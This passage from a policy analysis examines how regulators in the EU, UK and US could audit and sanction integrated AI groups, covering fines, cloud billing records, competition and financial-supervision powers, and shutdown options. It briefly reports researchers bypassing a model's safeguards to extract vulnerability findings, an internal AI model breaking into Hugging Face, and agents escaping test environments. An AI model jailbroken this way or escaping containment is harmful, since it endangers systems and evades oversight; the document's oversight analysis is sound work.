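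The Commission officials who enforce the Digital Services Act already receive risk assessments and audits from the largest platforms, but the AI Office cannot freely use these documents to enforce the AI Act. Recital 32 of the Digital Omnibus allows information obtained under one of these laws to be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A group that owns both a search engine and a frontier model could therefore refuse, and the AI Office would have to request the same documents again.

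National authorities also lose some power to act themselves. If the Irish regulator suspects that Google's assistant breaks the Act, it must ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The European Parliament and Council promised the office adequate resources, but only within the normal budget procedure. Until the money arrives, a small office will supervise the largest technology companies' products as well as their models.

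### Three percent of whose turnover?

The European Commission's *Article 101* applies the 3% cap on fines for model providers to "their annual total worldwide turnover", but doesn't make clear whether a laboratory's turnover includes that of its owners.

Take a laboratory with a turnover of €2 billion in a group with €350 billion:

- on the laboratory's turnover, the maximum fine is 0.03 × €2 billion = €60 million;
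- on the group's turnover, it is 0.03 × €350 billion = €10.5 billion.

The second figure is 175 times the first. A €60 million fine equals about 90 minutes of the group's revenue, so on the narrower reading the group might well prefer paying it to undergoing an evaluation that could take its best model off the market.

The wording of Article 101 better supports basing fines on the provider's own turnover, although Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* treats fines under the Act as based on group turnover. The article refers to "their" turnover, meaning that of providers, and the Act defines a provider as a person or body, such as a company, that develops a model and places it on the market. Article 99, on fines for AI systems, instead applies a percentage of turnover "if the offender is an undertaking", in the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. This summer the legislature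 added "same undertaking" to Article 75 and amended Article 99, but did not change Article 101.

On the present text, the laboratory would have the better case. The Commission can argue that a fine must be dissuasive, and that €60 million wouldn't dissuade such a group. It can also cite *ILVA* (2025), in which the Court of Justice used the whole economic unit's turnover to calculate the maximum fine under data protection law. But that law refers to an "undertaking" and Article 101 doesn't, and courts are reluctant to enlarge a penalty beyond its wording.

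A group might still not get the lower figure. If the laboratory trains the model and its parent sells it under the parent's name, the Commission can argue that the parent is the provider. The parent's own turnover would then count, without any need to discuss undertakings.

The Commission could also use the product rules, and would have good reason to start there because the fines can be much larger. A company that defies an inspection of an AI system under Article 75a faces a fine under Article 99, where the 3% is based on the undertaking's turnover. The group in the example could therefore be fined up to €10.5 billion for refusing an inspection of its chatbot, compared with €60 million for refusing a test of the model inside it. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company submits to the product inspection. If the group's turnover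 counts, that is about €48 million a day.

### What a supplier's records can prove

When a developer rents computing power from another company's cloud, that company's billing records show how many chips the developer used and for how long. An auditor can compare those records with the training runs the developer has declared.

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. One chip-hour is then 1.44 × 10^18 operations, and 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. Suppose also that the supplier billed a developer for 200 million chip-hours last year, but the developer's own records show only 60 million for training and 65 million for answering customers' questions. The other 75 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. They amount to about 1.08 × 10^26 operations, enough to train an undeclared frontier model.

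The gap might have an innocent cause, such as failed experiments or chips that the developer paid for but left idle. The supplier often can't tell what caused it, because customers encrypt their data and run their own software. Its records can confirm how much computing took place and when, and sometimes how much data left the data center, but not whether a model learned to help with bioweapons. If the developer uses three cloud companies, the auditor has to ask all three, since a run missing from one bill may be on another.

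A developer's closest partners may know much more, judging by the information the FTC found developers sharing with them. They also have a financial reason to protect the developer, as does any supplier that expects much of its future revenue from one customer. A supplier that owns no shares in the developer and has many other customers will know less but have less reason to lie. An auditor should ask for the billing record first, because a supplier would need to falsify its own accounts to change it.

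Auditors have long checked a client's bank balance by writing to the bank, and they need to send the enquiry directly. The Italian dairy company Parmalat collapsed in 2003 after Bank of America disowned a forged letter confirming an account of almost €4 billion. The auditors had reportedly sent their enquiry through Parmalat's own post. A developer that offers to "pass on" a cloud supplier's usage report would have the same chance to falsify it.

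### When the group holds every record

In an integrated group, the company that trained the model also employs the people who keep the cloud logs, count the chips and monitor the product. An auditor can still compare their records. A manager who wanted to hide a training run would have to involve several departments, though all of them answer to the same board.

Bernard Madoff's fraud, which came to light in December 2008, depended on a similar arrangement. His firm both managed and held its clients' money, so no outside custodian had records that contradicted the false statements he sent clients. The Securities and Exchange Commission tightened its rules a year later. An investment adviser that holds clients' assets itself, or through an affiliate, now generally needs an annual surprise examination by an independent accountant and a report on the custodian's controls.

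An AI audit law could do the same and require more checks when the computing supplier is an affiliate. The auditor could arrive unannounced and count the chips. It could also use records from outside the group, such as TSMC's count of the chips it made for Google or an electricity company's record of how much power a data centre drew. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a 100-megawatt data centre can run roughly 70,000 of them. At full load, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 41 days. If the group's logs show the data centre idle for six weeks but its electricity meter recorded full load, the auditor can ask the group to explain the difference. But an electricity bill can't show what the chips were doing, and a data centre with its own power station may not receive one.

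Integration makes an auditor's work easier when the company cooperates. The auditor can follow an agent from the instruction it received, through the servers it used, to the website it attacked, without having to negotiate with an outside cloud supplier or wait for its lawyers to approve access. After the Hugging Face break-in, an investigator needed records from two companies to see both sides. The independence between those companies is also valuable, and ownership can weaken it without anyone intending to. Once Nvidia, an investor in OpenAI, owns Hugging Face, it will also own the victim's records.

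### Which laws reach suppliers and affiliates

Broad investigative powers apply to almost anyone, while laws written for AI apply mostly to the developer. The FTC sent its 2024 orders to cloud companies as well as laboratories, and could do so again for a safety study. The FRONTIER Act would count an affiliate's money but leave the audit duties with the developer. Section 5 requires the developer to give an assessor access to its "systems". Section 4 doesn't specify who must give the compliance auditor access, and its penalties apply only to a frontier developer, so an affiliate that ran the servers and ignored the auditor would not itself owe a fine under that section.

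The position in early December 2026 is as follows.

| Law and status | Affiliate | Unaffiliated supplier |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92, on models: in force | Only if it is itself the model's provider | No direct duty; the provider has to arrange access |
| EU AI Act, Article 75a, on systems: in force | Yes, if it provides or deploys a system that the AI Office supervises | Generally not |
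| EU AI Act, Article 25(4), on suppliers to high-risk systems: enacted, applies from 2 December 2027 at the earliest | Arguably | Must agree in writing to give the system's provider necessary information and technical access |
| FTC Act, sections 6(b) and 20: in force | Yes | Yes |
| Defense Production Act, section 705: very probably in force | Yes, for a purpose under that Act | Yes, for a purpose under that Act |
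| Congressional subpoenas: in force | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315: enacted, audits from 2028 | Its revenue counts, but the developer owes the audit | No audit duty |
| FRONTIER Act, sections 4 and 5: bill | Its revenue and spending may count, but the developer owes access | The access clauses address the developer |

Article 25(4) is the closest the AI-specific laws come to binding a supplier, and the Digital Omnibus added fines for breaching it. It covers companies that supply tools, services or components for a high-risk AI system, and those services could include cloud computing. But it requires the supplier to help the provider comply, and the provider may be the company under investigation.

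In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to tell it when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was not final when President Biden left office, and it would not have covered American developers.

Legislators could close most of these gaps without regulating cloud companies as if they were developers. They could require developers to authorise their suppliers, in advance, to answer an auditor's questions about computing use directly. They could also give an affiliate that holds relevant records the same duty to produce them as the developer, with the same penalty. American courts do something close to this in lawsuits, where a company often has to hand over documents that it has the legal right to obtain from a subsidiary. But when a laboratory's servers belong to its parent, the law needs to state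 the parent's duty explicitly, because a subsidiary can rarely order its owner to do anything.

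## Audit powers that apply because a company is dominant or critical

Some of the broadest powers to inspect AI companies come from laws outside AI regulation. They often let officials enter offices and question staff as well as read source code, a combination the European Commission lacks when it investigates models under the AI Act. But they cover only companies that are very large, or so hard to replace that their failure would hurt others, and officials can use them only to investigate competition, online content or financial stability. These laws therefore apply to Google and Amazon much more easily than to a small laboratory with an equally dangerous model.

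### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The main numerical tests are a market value of at least €75 billion or annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, and a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. After a market investigation, the Commission can also designate a company that falls short of these numbers.

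Article 21 lets the Commission demand access to any data and algorithms, information about testing, and an explanation of how they work. Under Article 23 it can inspect premises, seal rooms and bring outside auditors. Article 26 lets it appoint independent experts and auditors to monitor compliance. The Act treats a corporate group as one undertaking, so a gatekeeper can't object that a sister company runs the servers.

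A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover, and up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each further day it refuses. For a group with a turnover of €350 billion, the one-off fine could reach €3.5 billion.

The DMA covers search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models as such. The Act applies to a model when a gatekeeper builds it into a designated service, as Google has done with its search engine. In July 2026 the Commission decided how Google must share search data under the Act, and rival chatbots with a search function can qualify to receive it, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

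Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure may be the next designated services. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* puts their shares of the European cloud market at 30% and 25%. In June the Commission provisionally found that both should be designated, although neither meets the numerical thresholds. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports that the Commission called AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" in customers' choice of cloud. On 30 November, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* cited two unnamed people who expected the final decision within weeks. The companies would then have six months to comply.

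If AWS is designated under the DMA, the Commission could inspect it to check whether Amazon favours its own AI services over a competitor's. The inspectors might come across logs that point to an undeclared training run, but they would have no right to search for one because the DMA doesn't prohibit such runs. Google Cloud, the third-largest provider, is not part of the investigation, although Google is a gatekeeper for other services.

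### ChatGPT's annual audit under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an outside audit every year. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it answers prompts partly by searching the web (Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing have had the same status since 2023, and both now contain AI features.

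Under Article 37, the company hires and pays the auditor. It must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer oral and written questions, and not hamper the audit. The Commission's detailed rules let the auditor test algorithms. The Illinois law gives auditors no express right to question anyone.

The DSA audit is also partly an adequacy assessment. Companies must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, so the auditor has to judge both whether these measures exist and whether they work. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't.

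Article 37 of the DSA requires auditors to have proven expertise but not a licence, although Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* describes them as accredited. It bars auditors that have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months or have audited it under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years. The first designated platforms had a year to complete an audit and up to three more months to publish it. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's first audit would become public in spring 2028.

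The Commission can also investigate companies itself under the DSA, with inspection powers much like those in the DMA. It has already used the DSA on AI products. In May 2024 it gave Microsoft ten days to hand over internal documents about the risks of generative AI in Bing, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into how X had deployed Grok.

OpenAI and the Commission could dispute how much of ChatGPT the audit covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI could argue that the audit excludes answers written without a web search. The Commission could reply that Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems", and that the same model writes answers with or without a search. I think the Commission has the better argument where one model writes both kinds of answer,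 but the case is less clear for a separate coding agent sold under the ChatGPT name.

### Tests on demand in the United Kingdom

Section 69 of Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) make a company perform a demonstration or test that the CMA specifies, or change its usual conduct so that officials can observe the effect. The CMA could, for example, make Google run 10,000 searches with and without AI summaries and hand over the results. Section 69 is one of the most explicit powers anywhere to order an experiment, and American investigators have no equally explicit power.

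The CMA can also commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom it appoints or tells the company to appoint, at the company's expense. If the company refuses to cooperate, the CMA can fine it up to 1% of its worldwide turnover, plus daily penalties.

The regime applies to companies with "strategic market status", which requires substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity, a position of strategic significance, and turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide. The CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025. The designation covers AI Overviews (the summaries above search results) and AI Mode (Google's conversational search). It excludes the Gemini assistant, though the CMA is keeping that exclusion under review. The exclusion is a little arbitrary, because Gemini models also power AI Mode. The CMA can order a test of how AI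 Mode uses a newspaper's articles, but the designation doesn't cover the same behaviour in the assistant.

In June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*). Publishers can also stop Google from using their content to fine-tune its models. Google has nine months to make the changes and must send the CMA compliance reports, with supporting data, every six months in the first year (Verdict, *UK's CMA imposes new rules on Google search to protect publishers*). Google writes these reports itself, but the CMA could use section 69 to check them.

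On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft in business software, which increasingly includes the Copilot assistant. According to Mondaq's *Getting Down To Business?*, the CMA had decided to examine Microsoft's AI products because they "span every layer of the technology stack". It must make a final decision by February. The Act's information powers also apply during an investigation, so the CMA can gather evidence in the meantime, probably including tests of Copilot.

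The CMA has not opened a similar investigation into cloud services. It is working with Amazon and Microsoft to make switching providers easier, and is keeping the option of a formal investigation under review, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. The EU could therefore inspect AWS as a gatekeeper while the CMA relies on the company's cooperation.

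### Technical committees in American antitrust cases

A US court can give a team of experts long-term access to a company that has broken antitrust law. The 2002 judgment against Microsoft created a technical committee of three experts. The government plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, those two chose the third, and the court appointed them all. The committee had offices on Microsoft's campus at the company's expense, and could interview its staff and study its software's source code.

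The judgment required Microsoft to give competitors technical documentation, and the committee's tests exposed serious gaps in that documentation. Partly because of delays in the documentation, the judge kept parts of the five-year judgment in force until 2011. But the judgment barred anyone from using the committee's findings as evidence in court, so the government had to prove any violation separately.

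The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) sets up a five-member committee for Google. The federal government, one group of states and Google each choose a member, and a majority of those three choose the other two. The court then appoints them, and Google pays for the committee. Google can object to a choice only if the person fails the eligibility rules, which exclude anyone with a disqualifying conflict of interest. Unless the court makes an exception, members also can't have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before they join, or work for either until a year after they leave.

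The committee may "study, interrogate, and interact with" Google's source code and algorithms. On reasonable notice, it can also interview any employee, copy any document, enter any building and get reasonable access to any system that Google's staff can use. On its face, this access includes the systems that hold Gemini's weights. Unlike Anthropic's agreement with METR, the judgment doesn't exclude details of model architecture. But the committee may use its access only to monitor Google's compliance.

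In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta explained that the search case covers AI because chatbots had become a threat to traditional search engines, and he wanted to stop Google from carrying its dominance in search into the new market. The plaintiffs' definition would have covered every product that uses generative AI, but Mehta limited it to products whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics from public information. The Gemini chatbot fits that description, but the AI functions inside Gmail and Photos don't, and a specialised model for finding software flaws probably doesn't either.

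The committee is at work, but the remedies it is supposed to oversee are late. Koenig (2026) reports in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* that on 30 October Mehta expressed concern about how long the preparations were taking. In November the committee advised him that Google could share search results with AI companies while preventing "grounding", in which a model bases its answers on those results (Koenig, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*).

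The judgment is due to last six years, but both sides have appealed. Google wants to overturn the finding that it broke the law, while the government wants tougher remedies, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Koenig's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* (2026) reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December. If Google wins outright, the committee will lose its powers.

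### Trustees who watch over a merger

A competition authority can also require outside monitoring as a condition of approving a merger. In December 2020, the European Commission let Google buy Fitbit provided that Google kept European users' health data out of its advertising for ten years. A monitoring trustee checks Google's compliance and has access to its staff, records, facilities and technical information. In EU cases, the merging companies usually propose and pay the trustee, but the Commission must approve the choice.

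The same arrangement could suit an AI deal. An authority that feared Nvidia would use Hugging Face to favour its own chips could require equal treatment of models built for other chips. A trustee would then inspect the code that ranks models on the site, but would have no reason to check whether those models were safe.

A monitoring trustee also requires a merger, but many of the most important AI deals are partnerships. By March 2025 the CMA had examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and had concluded that none qualified for merger review.

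### Suppliers that banks depend on

Financial regulators have long worried that one failed supplier could disrupt many banks at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European financial supervisory authorities designate technology suppliers as critical. They consider how many financial firms rely on a supplier for important functions and how hard that supplier would be to replace. One of the authorities becomes the designated supplier's lead overseer and can demand documents, summon managers to explain them, and inspect offices and data centres. It can inspect sites outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the host country's authority does not object.

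The first list, published on 18 November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It also included Accenture, which Anthropic has since named as an embedded evaluator. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, but a model developer could be added if enough banks came to depend directly on its models.

A supplier that refuses access faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for no more than six months. For a supplier with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €548,000 a day, or €100 million over six months. The overseer can only recommend security improvements, but it can publicise a supplier's refusal to make them.

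Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability, and the financial regulators can then demand information and skilled persons' reports from them. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. The House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

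In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal regulators examine a company's work for a bank as if the bank did that work on its own premises, without first putting the company on a list. Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia in April 2019. According to The Wall Street Journal, Amazon let them read some documents on its laptops but not take anything away.

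The 1962 Act covers clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar work. An examiner could probably review a model that analyses a bank's loan applications, including how its developer tests and secures it. The examination would not cover the developer's work for hospitals.

### Testing for catastrophic risk

None of these laws was written to address catastrophic risk from AI. An official who wanted to test a model's knowledge of pathogens would have to connect the test to the law's purpose, which is much easier under some laws than others.

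The DSA offers the best chance. Its list of systemic risks includes negative effects on public security and public health, and covers risks from the way people use a service. ChatGPT's search function could harm both if it helped someone find and combine instructions for growing a pathogen. The Commission or an annual auditor could therefore ask OpenAI how it had assessed this risk, and the Commission could probably require evidence from tests. But the DSA regulates services that people in the EU use, so it wouldn't justify a test of the internal research model that broke into Hugging Face.

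The Commission must use its DMA powers to keep markets fair and open, but safety could become relevant if a gatekeeper used it as a defence. Google has to let competitors' services work with the Android features that its own services use, except where a restriction is strictly necessary to protect the system's integrity. If Google blocked another company's AI agent because it might damage users' phones, the Commission could demand the evidence and ask whether Google's own Gemini was any safer. A test of Gemini's knowledge of pathogens would be irrelevant to that dispute.

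The CMA's test power has a similar limit. Section 69 serves the CMA's work on digital markets, and British courts can quash a decision that uses a statutory power for another purpose. The CMA might argue that a dominant company gains an unfair advantage by skipping costly safety tests. That argument could justify asking what the company spends on testing, but it would hardly justify the CMA's own pathogen test.

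Financial supervisors are well placed to investigate cyberattacks but not bioweapons, because DORA is about keeping banks' technology secure and available. If a cloud company's own AI agents could break out of a test environment and reach systems that banks use, the lead overseer could ask how the company contains them, even if the model was never for sale. An integrated group is therefore open to more questions than an independent laboratory. The overseer could question Google's cloud arm about Google's agents, but the supplier list gives it no such authority over OpenAI.

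| Power and status in early December 2026 | AI or cloud services covered | Who examines | Use against catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act: in force | AI features in designated services such as Google Search; AWS and Azure under review | The Commission, with auditors it appoints | Only where a gatekeeper relies on safety as a defence |
| Digital Services Act: in force, with ChatGPT's extra duties due in January 2027 | Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT | An auditor the company hires, and the Commission | Probably, for services available to the public |
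| UK digital markets regime: in force | AI Overviews and AI Mode; Copilot under investigation | The CMA or a skilled person | Very unlikely |
| Google search judgment: in force, under appeal | The Gemini chatbot and similar Google products | A committee the court appoints | No |
| DORA: in force | AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, among others | A European financial authority | Cyberattacks that threaten financial firms |
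| UK critical third parties: in force | None by January 2026 | Financial regulators or a skilled person | Cyberattacks that threaten financial firms |
| US Bank Service Company Act: in force | Covered work for banks; no public list | Federal bank examiners | Only as it affects the bank |

### Passing findings to an AI regulator

A DMA inspector at a cloud company might come across evidence of a dangerous model, such as records of a huge training run that the developer never reported to the AI Office. Article 36 of the DMA restricts the use of such information to the DMA's own purposes, with a few exceptions that don't include the AI Act. Information from a DSA case is similarly restricted unless the company consents.

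EU case law suggests a lawful way for the AI Office to obtain the training records. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can't use what it finds in an inspection for a different purpose, but may open a new inquiry to verify what it learned. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the court added that national authorities couldn't use information from the Commission as evidence, but didn't have to ignore it and could use it to justify opening their own case. By analogy, the AI Office could ask the developer for the same records under Article 91 of the AI Act and rely on the answer. The developer would probably object that it was unlawful to pass the information to the AI Office in the first place, and no court has yet applied these rulings to the AI Act.

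The British restriction is harder to get around. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, it is a crime for the CMA to disclose confidential information about a business unless an exception applies. One exception allows disclosure to help other public bodies carry out their functions under listed statutes. The AI Security Institute has no statutory functions, so the CMA would probably need the company's consent to warn the institute about a model. If Parliament creates an AI regulator, it should add the regulator's statute to the list.

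In the United States, how freely audit evidence can be shared depends on who finds it. Google's technical committee can report to the plaintiffs and the court, but its members may not make public statements about their work. They would need the court's permission or a provision in the court's confidentiality order to brief the government's AI testers at CAISI. Bank regulators have more freedom because their rules generally let them share confidential examination findings with other federal agencies.

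Legislators could solve much of this with a narrow exception for evidence of a risk of mass harm. A competition official who saw signs of an undeclared frontier model, for example, could send the evidence to the AI regulator, which would keep it confidential and use it to decide whether to investigate. The regulator would have to gather its own evidence under its own statute before it could fine the developer, so companies would keep most of the protection they have now.

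## Enforcing an audit against a supplier that many depend on

When a company refuses an audit, the regulator has to punish it without knowing whether its model is dangerous. If the company agrees to the audit and fails, the regulator knows about the danger but may be unable to switch the model off without hurting hospitals, banks and its own government. Both problems are worse when the company is an integrated group, because it can afford most fines and may supply the same customer with cloud services, a model and office software.

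### What each sanction costs

Suppose a group earns $350 billion a year, including $100 million a day from one model. The table shows what it and its customers would lose.

| Sanction | Cost to the group | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Daily penalty of $1 million, as in the FRONTIER Act (a bill) | $365 million a year, less than four days of the model's revenue | Almost none |
| Fine of 3% of turnover, the EU maximum, if the whole group's turnover counts | $10.5 billion, or 105 days of the model's revenue | Almost none |
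| Ban on releasing new models | Small at first, then growing as competitors move ahead | They keep what they have but miss improvements |
| Suspension for 45 days | $4.5 billion in revenue, plus any customers who leave | They lose the model, perhaps within hours |
| Recall | $36.5 billion a year until the group has a replacement | They lose the model for good and must delete any copies they run themselves |

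A penalty of $1 million a day is 1% of the model's daily revenue. If the group expects an audit to keep the model off the market for a week, refusing the audit for a year would cost it less than the lost sales. The large European fine is a better deterrent, but the group can keep selling the model after paying it.

A release ban is a better response to a refused audit because it harms customers little and puts more pressure on the group each time a competitor launches a model. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the ban in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also cover open-source releases, so a developer couldn't avoid it by giving the weights away.

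### Banks that were too important to close

Authorities have struggled to punish large banks because so many others depend on them. In 2012 HSBC admitted to failures that had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through it. A conviction could have led to the bank losing its American licence, and prosecutors settled for $1.9 billion and five years under an independent monitor. A Republican staff report in the House of Representatives later found that the Justice Department's leaders had overruled an internal recommendation to prosecute because they feared harming the financial system. Attorney General Eric Holder told senators in 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, though he later said that no bank was too big to jail.

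Two large banks, Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas, pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2014, and both stayed open. New York's banking regulator also barred BNP Paribas from clearing certain dollar payments for a year, mostly in its oil and gas business. The ban started six months after the settlement, so customers had time to make other arrangements. The authorities could punish these banks severely because they had found penalties that would not force them to close.

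AI groups may be acquiring similar protection. Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, has asked whether AI is becoming too big to fail (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’*). He was concerned about the scale of investment. At that scale, a long suspension could hurt lenders and shareholders as well as users. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants governments to prepare now to resist bailout demands (Sherer, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*). A group that expects no bailout has more reason to fear a sanction, but a hospital that relies on its software could still lose service during a suspension.

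### The shutdown of June 2026

The US government has already used export controls once to take a leading model off the market. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

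The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that weaker models could do the same. The company trained a new classifier, a small AI system that blocks dangerous requests. It says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases.

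The US government's letter directing Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Customers therefore had no time to prepare. Within a week, a congressional letter warned that businesses and public agencies had come to rely on such models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

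On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The list covered US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to DW. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that his letter made no such exemption for Fable 5, which returned on 1 July after the government lifted the controls.

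The government can suspend a frontier model, at least for 19 days. This case was easy because Anthropic's older models kept running and the two suspended models had been out for only three days, so hardly anyone could have reorganised their work around them. A model that hospitals had used for two years would be much harder to suspend, which is a good reason to audit models before release.

### A failed assessment

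Suppose a cloud service runs a model that drafts patient notes in 300 hospitals and screens payments for fraud at 40 banks. The hospitals and banks have used it for two years. An assessor finds that a determined user can get past the model's bioweapons safeguards, and the company needs 45 days to fix them. The regulator has three options.

Suppose a full suspension costs the hospitals and banks a total of $20 million a day, or $900 million over the 45 days. Suppose also that a biological attack would do $90 billion in damage and that suspension removes the risk entirely. Suspension is then worth the cost if the chance of such an attack in that period is above $900 million / $90 billion, or 1%. A regulator would probably hesitate even if the true chance were 2%, because nobody can measure it precisely and the hospitals' losses would be in the news by the next morning.

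A freeze on new versions would spare customers but leave the flawed version in use. A badly drafted freeze could also block the fix, as it might have blocked Anthropic's new classifier in June. A freeze is therefore better suited to a company that refuses an audit.

Under supervised operation, the hospitals and banks keep access to the model, while the group cuts off the general public and takes no new customers. The service does not answer detailed questions about pathogens, which clerks drafting patient notes seldom need to ask. The assessor repeats the failed test every week, and an official can order a shutdown if someone at an approved hospital starts probing for the flaw. If the group misses its deadline, the regulator suspends the model for one set of customers at a time, with advance notice.

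Supervised operation is the best choice here, because it cuts off most of the people who might misuse the model but few of those who need it. The regulator should choose full suspension if an attack is under way, or if the filters can't separate dangerous questions from ordinary hospital work. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would allow either course. Lori Trahan's office says each order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary of commerce would have to rescind it once the developer met them.

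### Making a shutdown survivable

Suppose every hospital and bank has a tested backup that cuts their combined losses to $2 million a day. A 45-day suspension would then cost $90 million, and would be worthwhile at a 0.1% chance of an attack. The group would also have more reason to cooperate, because the regulator's threat would be more credible.

The EU's financial resilience law, DORA, already requires banks to keep exit plans for services that support important functions. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using a critical supplier until it deals with the risks that regulators have identified. This could work better than an order to the supplier, because European regulators can more easily enforce orders against banks. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control those regulators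 have over American cloud companies. The official who directs the joint oversight expects AI companies to qualify as critical suppliers in future, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*.

A backup from the same corporate group may fail at the same time as the original. CNA reports that a Google Cloud outage in October disrupted several European financial firms for hours, and that a Microsoft outage in November lasted 24 hours. A backup from a separate supplier avoids that problem, unless, say, 40 banks have chosen the same supplier and it doesn't have enough chips to take them all on at once.

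The EU's Data Act makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. A customer may have to give up to two months' notice, and the move should normally take no more than 30 days. This works for a bank that wants a better price, but it is too slow if a suspension takes effect the same evening. In *Outage Chaos*, Mir (2026) proposes using antitrust law and interoperability requirements to reduce dependence on a few clouds, so that customers can combine services from different companies. Even then, staff would have to adapt. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that swapping one model for another takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

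#### Tightening a sanction by degrees

Regulators can tighten a sanction gradually. After staff at Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, the Federal Reserve barred the bank in February 2018 from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. Customers kept their accounts. The restriction lasted until June 2025, so it evidently wasn't severe enough to force quick reform. A regulator facing a group that refused an audit could ban new releases after 30 days and new customers after 60, and leave suspension for later.

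#### Replacing the managers or dividing the group

EU banking law lets supervisors appoint a temporary administrator to run a failing bank or one that has seriously broken the rules, normally for up to a year. An administrator at an AI company could keep the service running and give the auditor the files the old managers had withheld. No AI law provides for this. The administrator would depend on engineers who could easily find jobs with a competitor, so a monitor with power only over the audit might be safer.

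Structural separation means putting parts of a group into different companies, with or without different owners. Since 2019 Britain's largest banks have had to keep everyday deposits and payments in a separate company from their investment banking. An AI group could separate its cloud business from its laboratory in the same way. A regulator could then restrict the laboratory without threatening the cloud. If the two companies also had different owners, the cloud's records would be independent of the laboratory. But separation wouldn't help a hospital whose software works only with the suspended model. The Digital Markets Act allows structural remedies against a gatekeeper that persistently breaks the Act's rules, but not for a failed safety audit.

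### When the government is a customer

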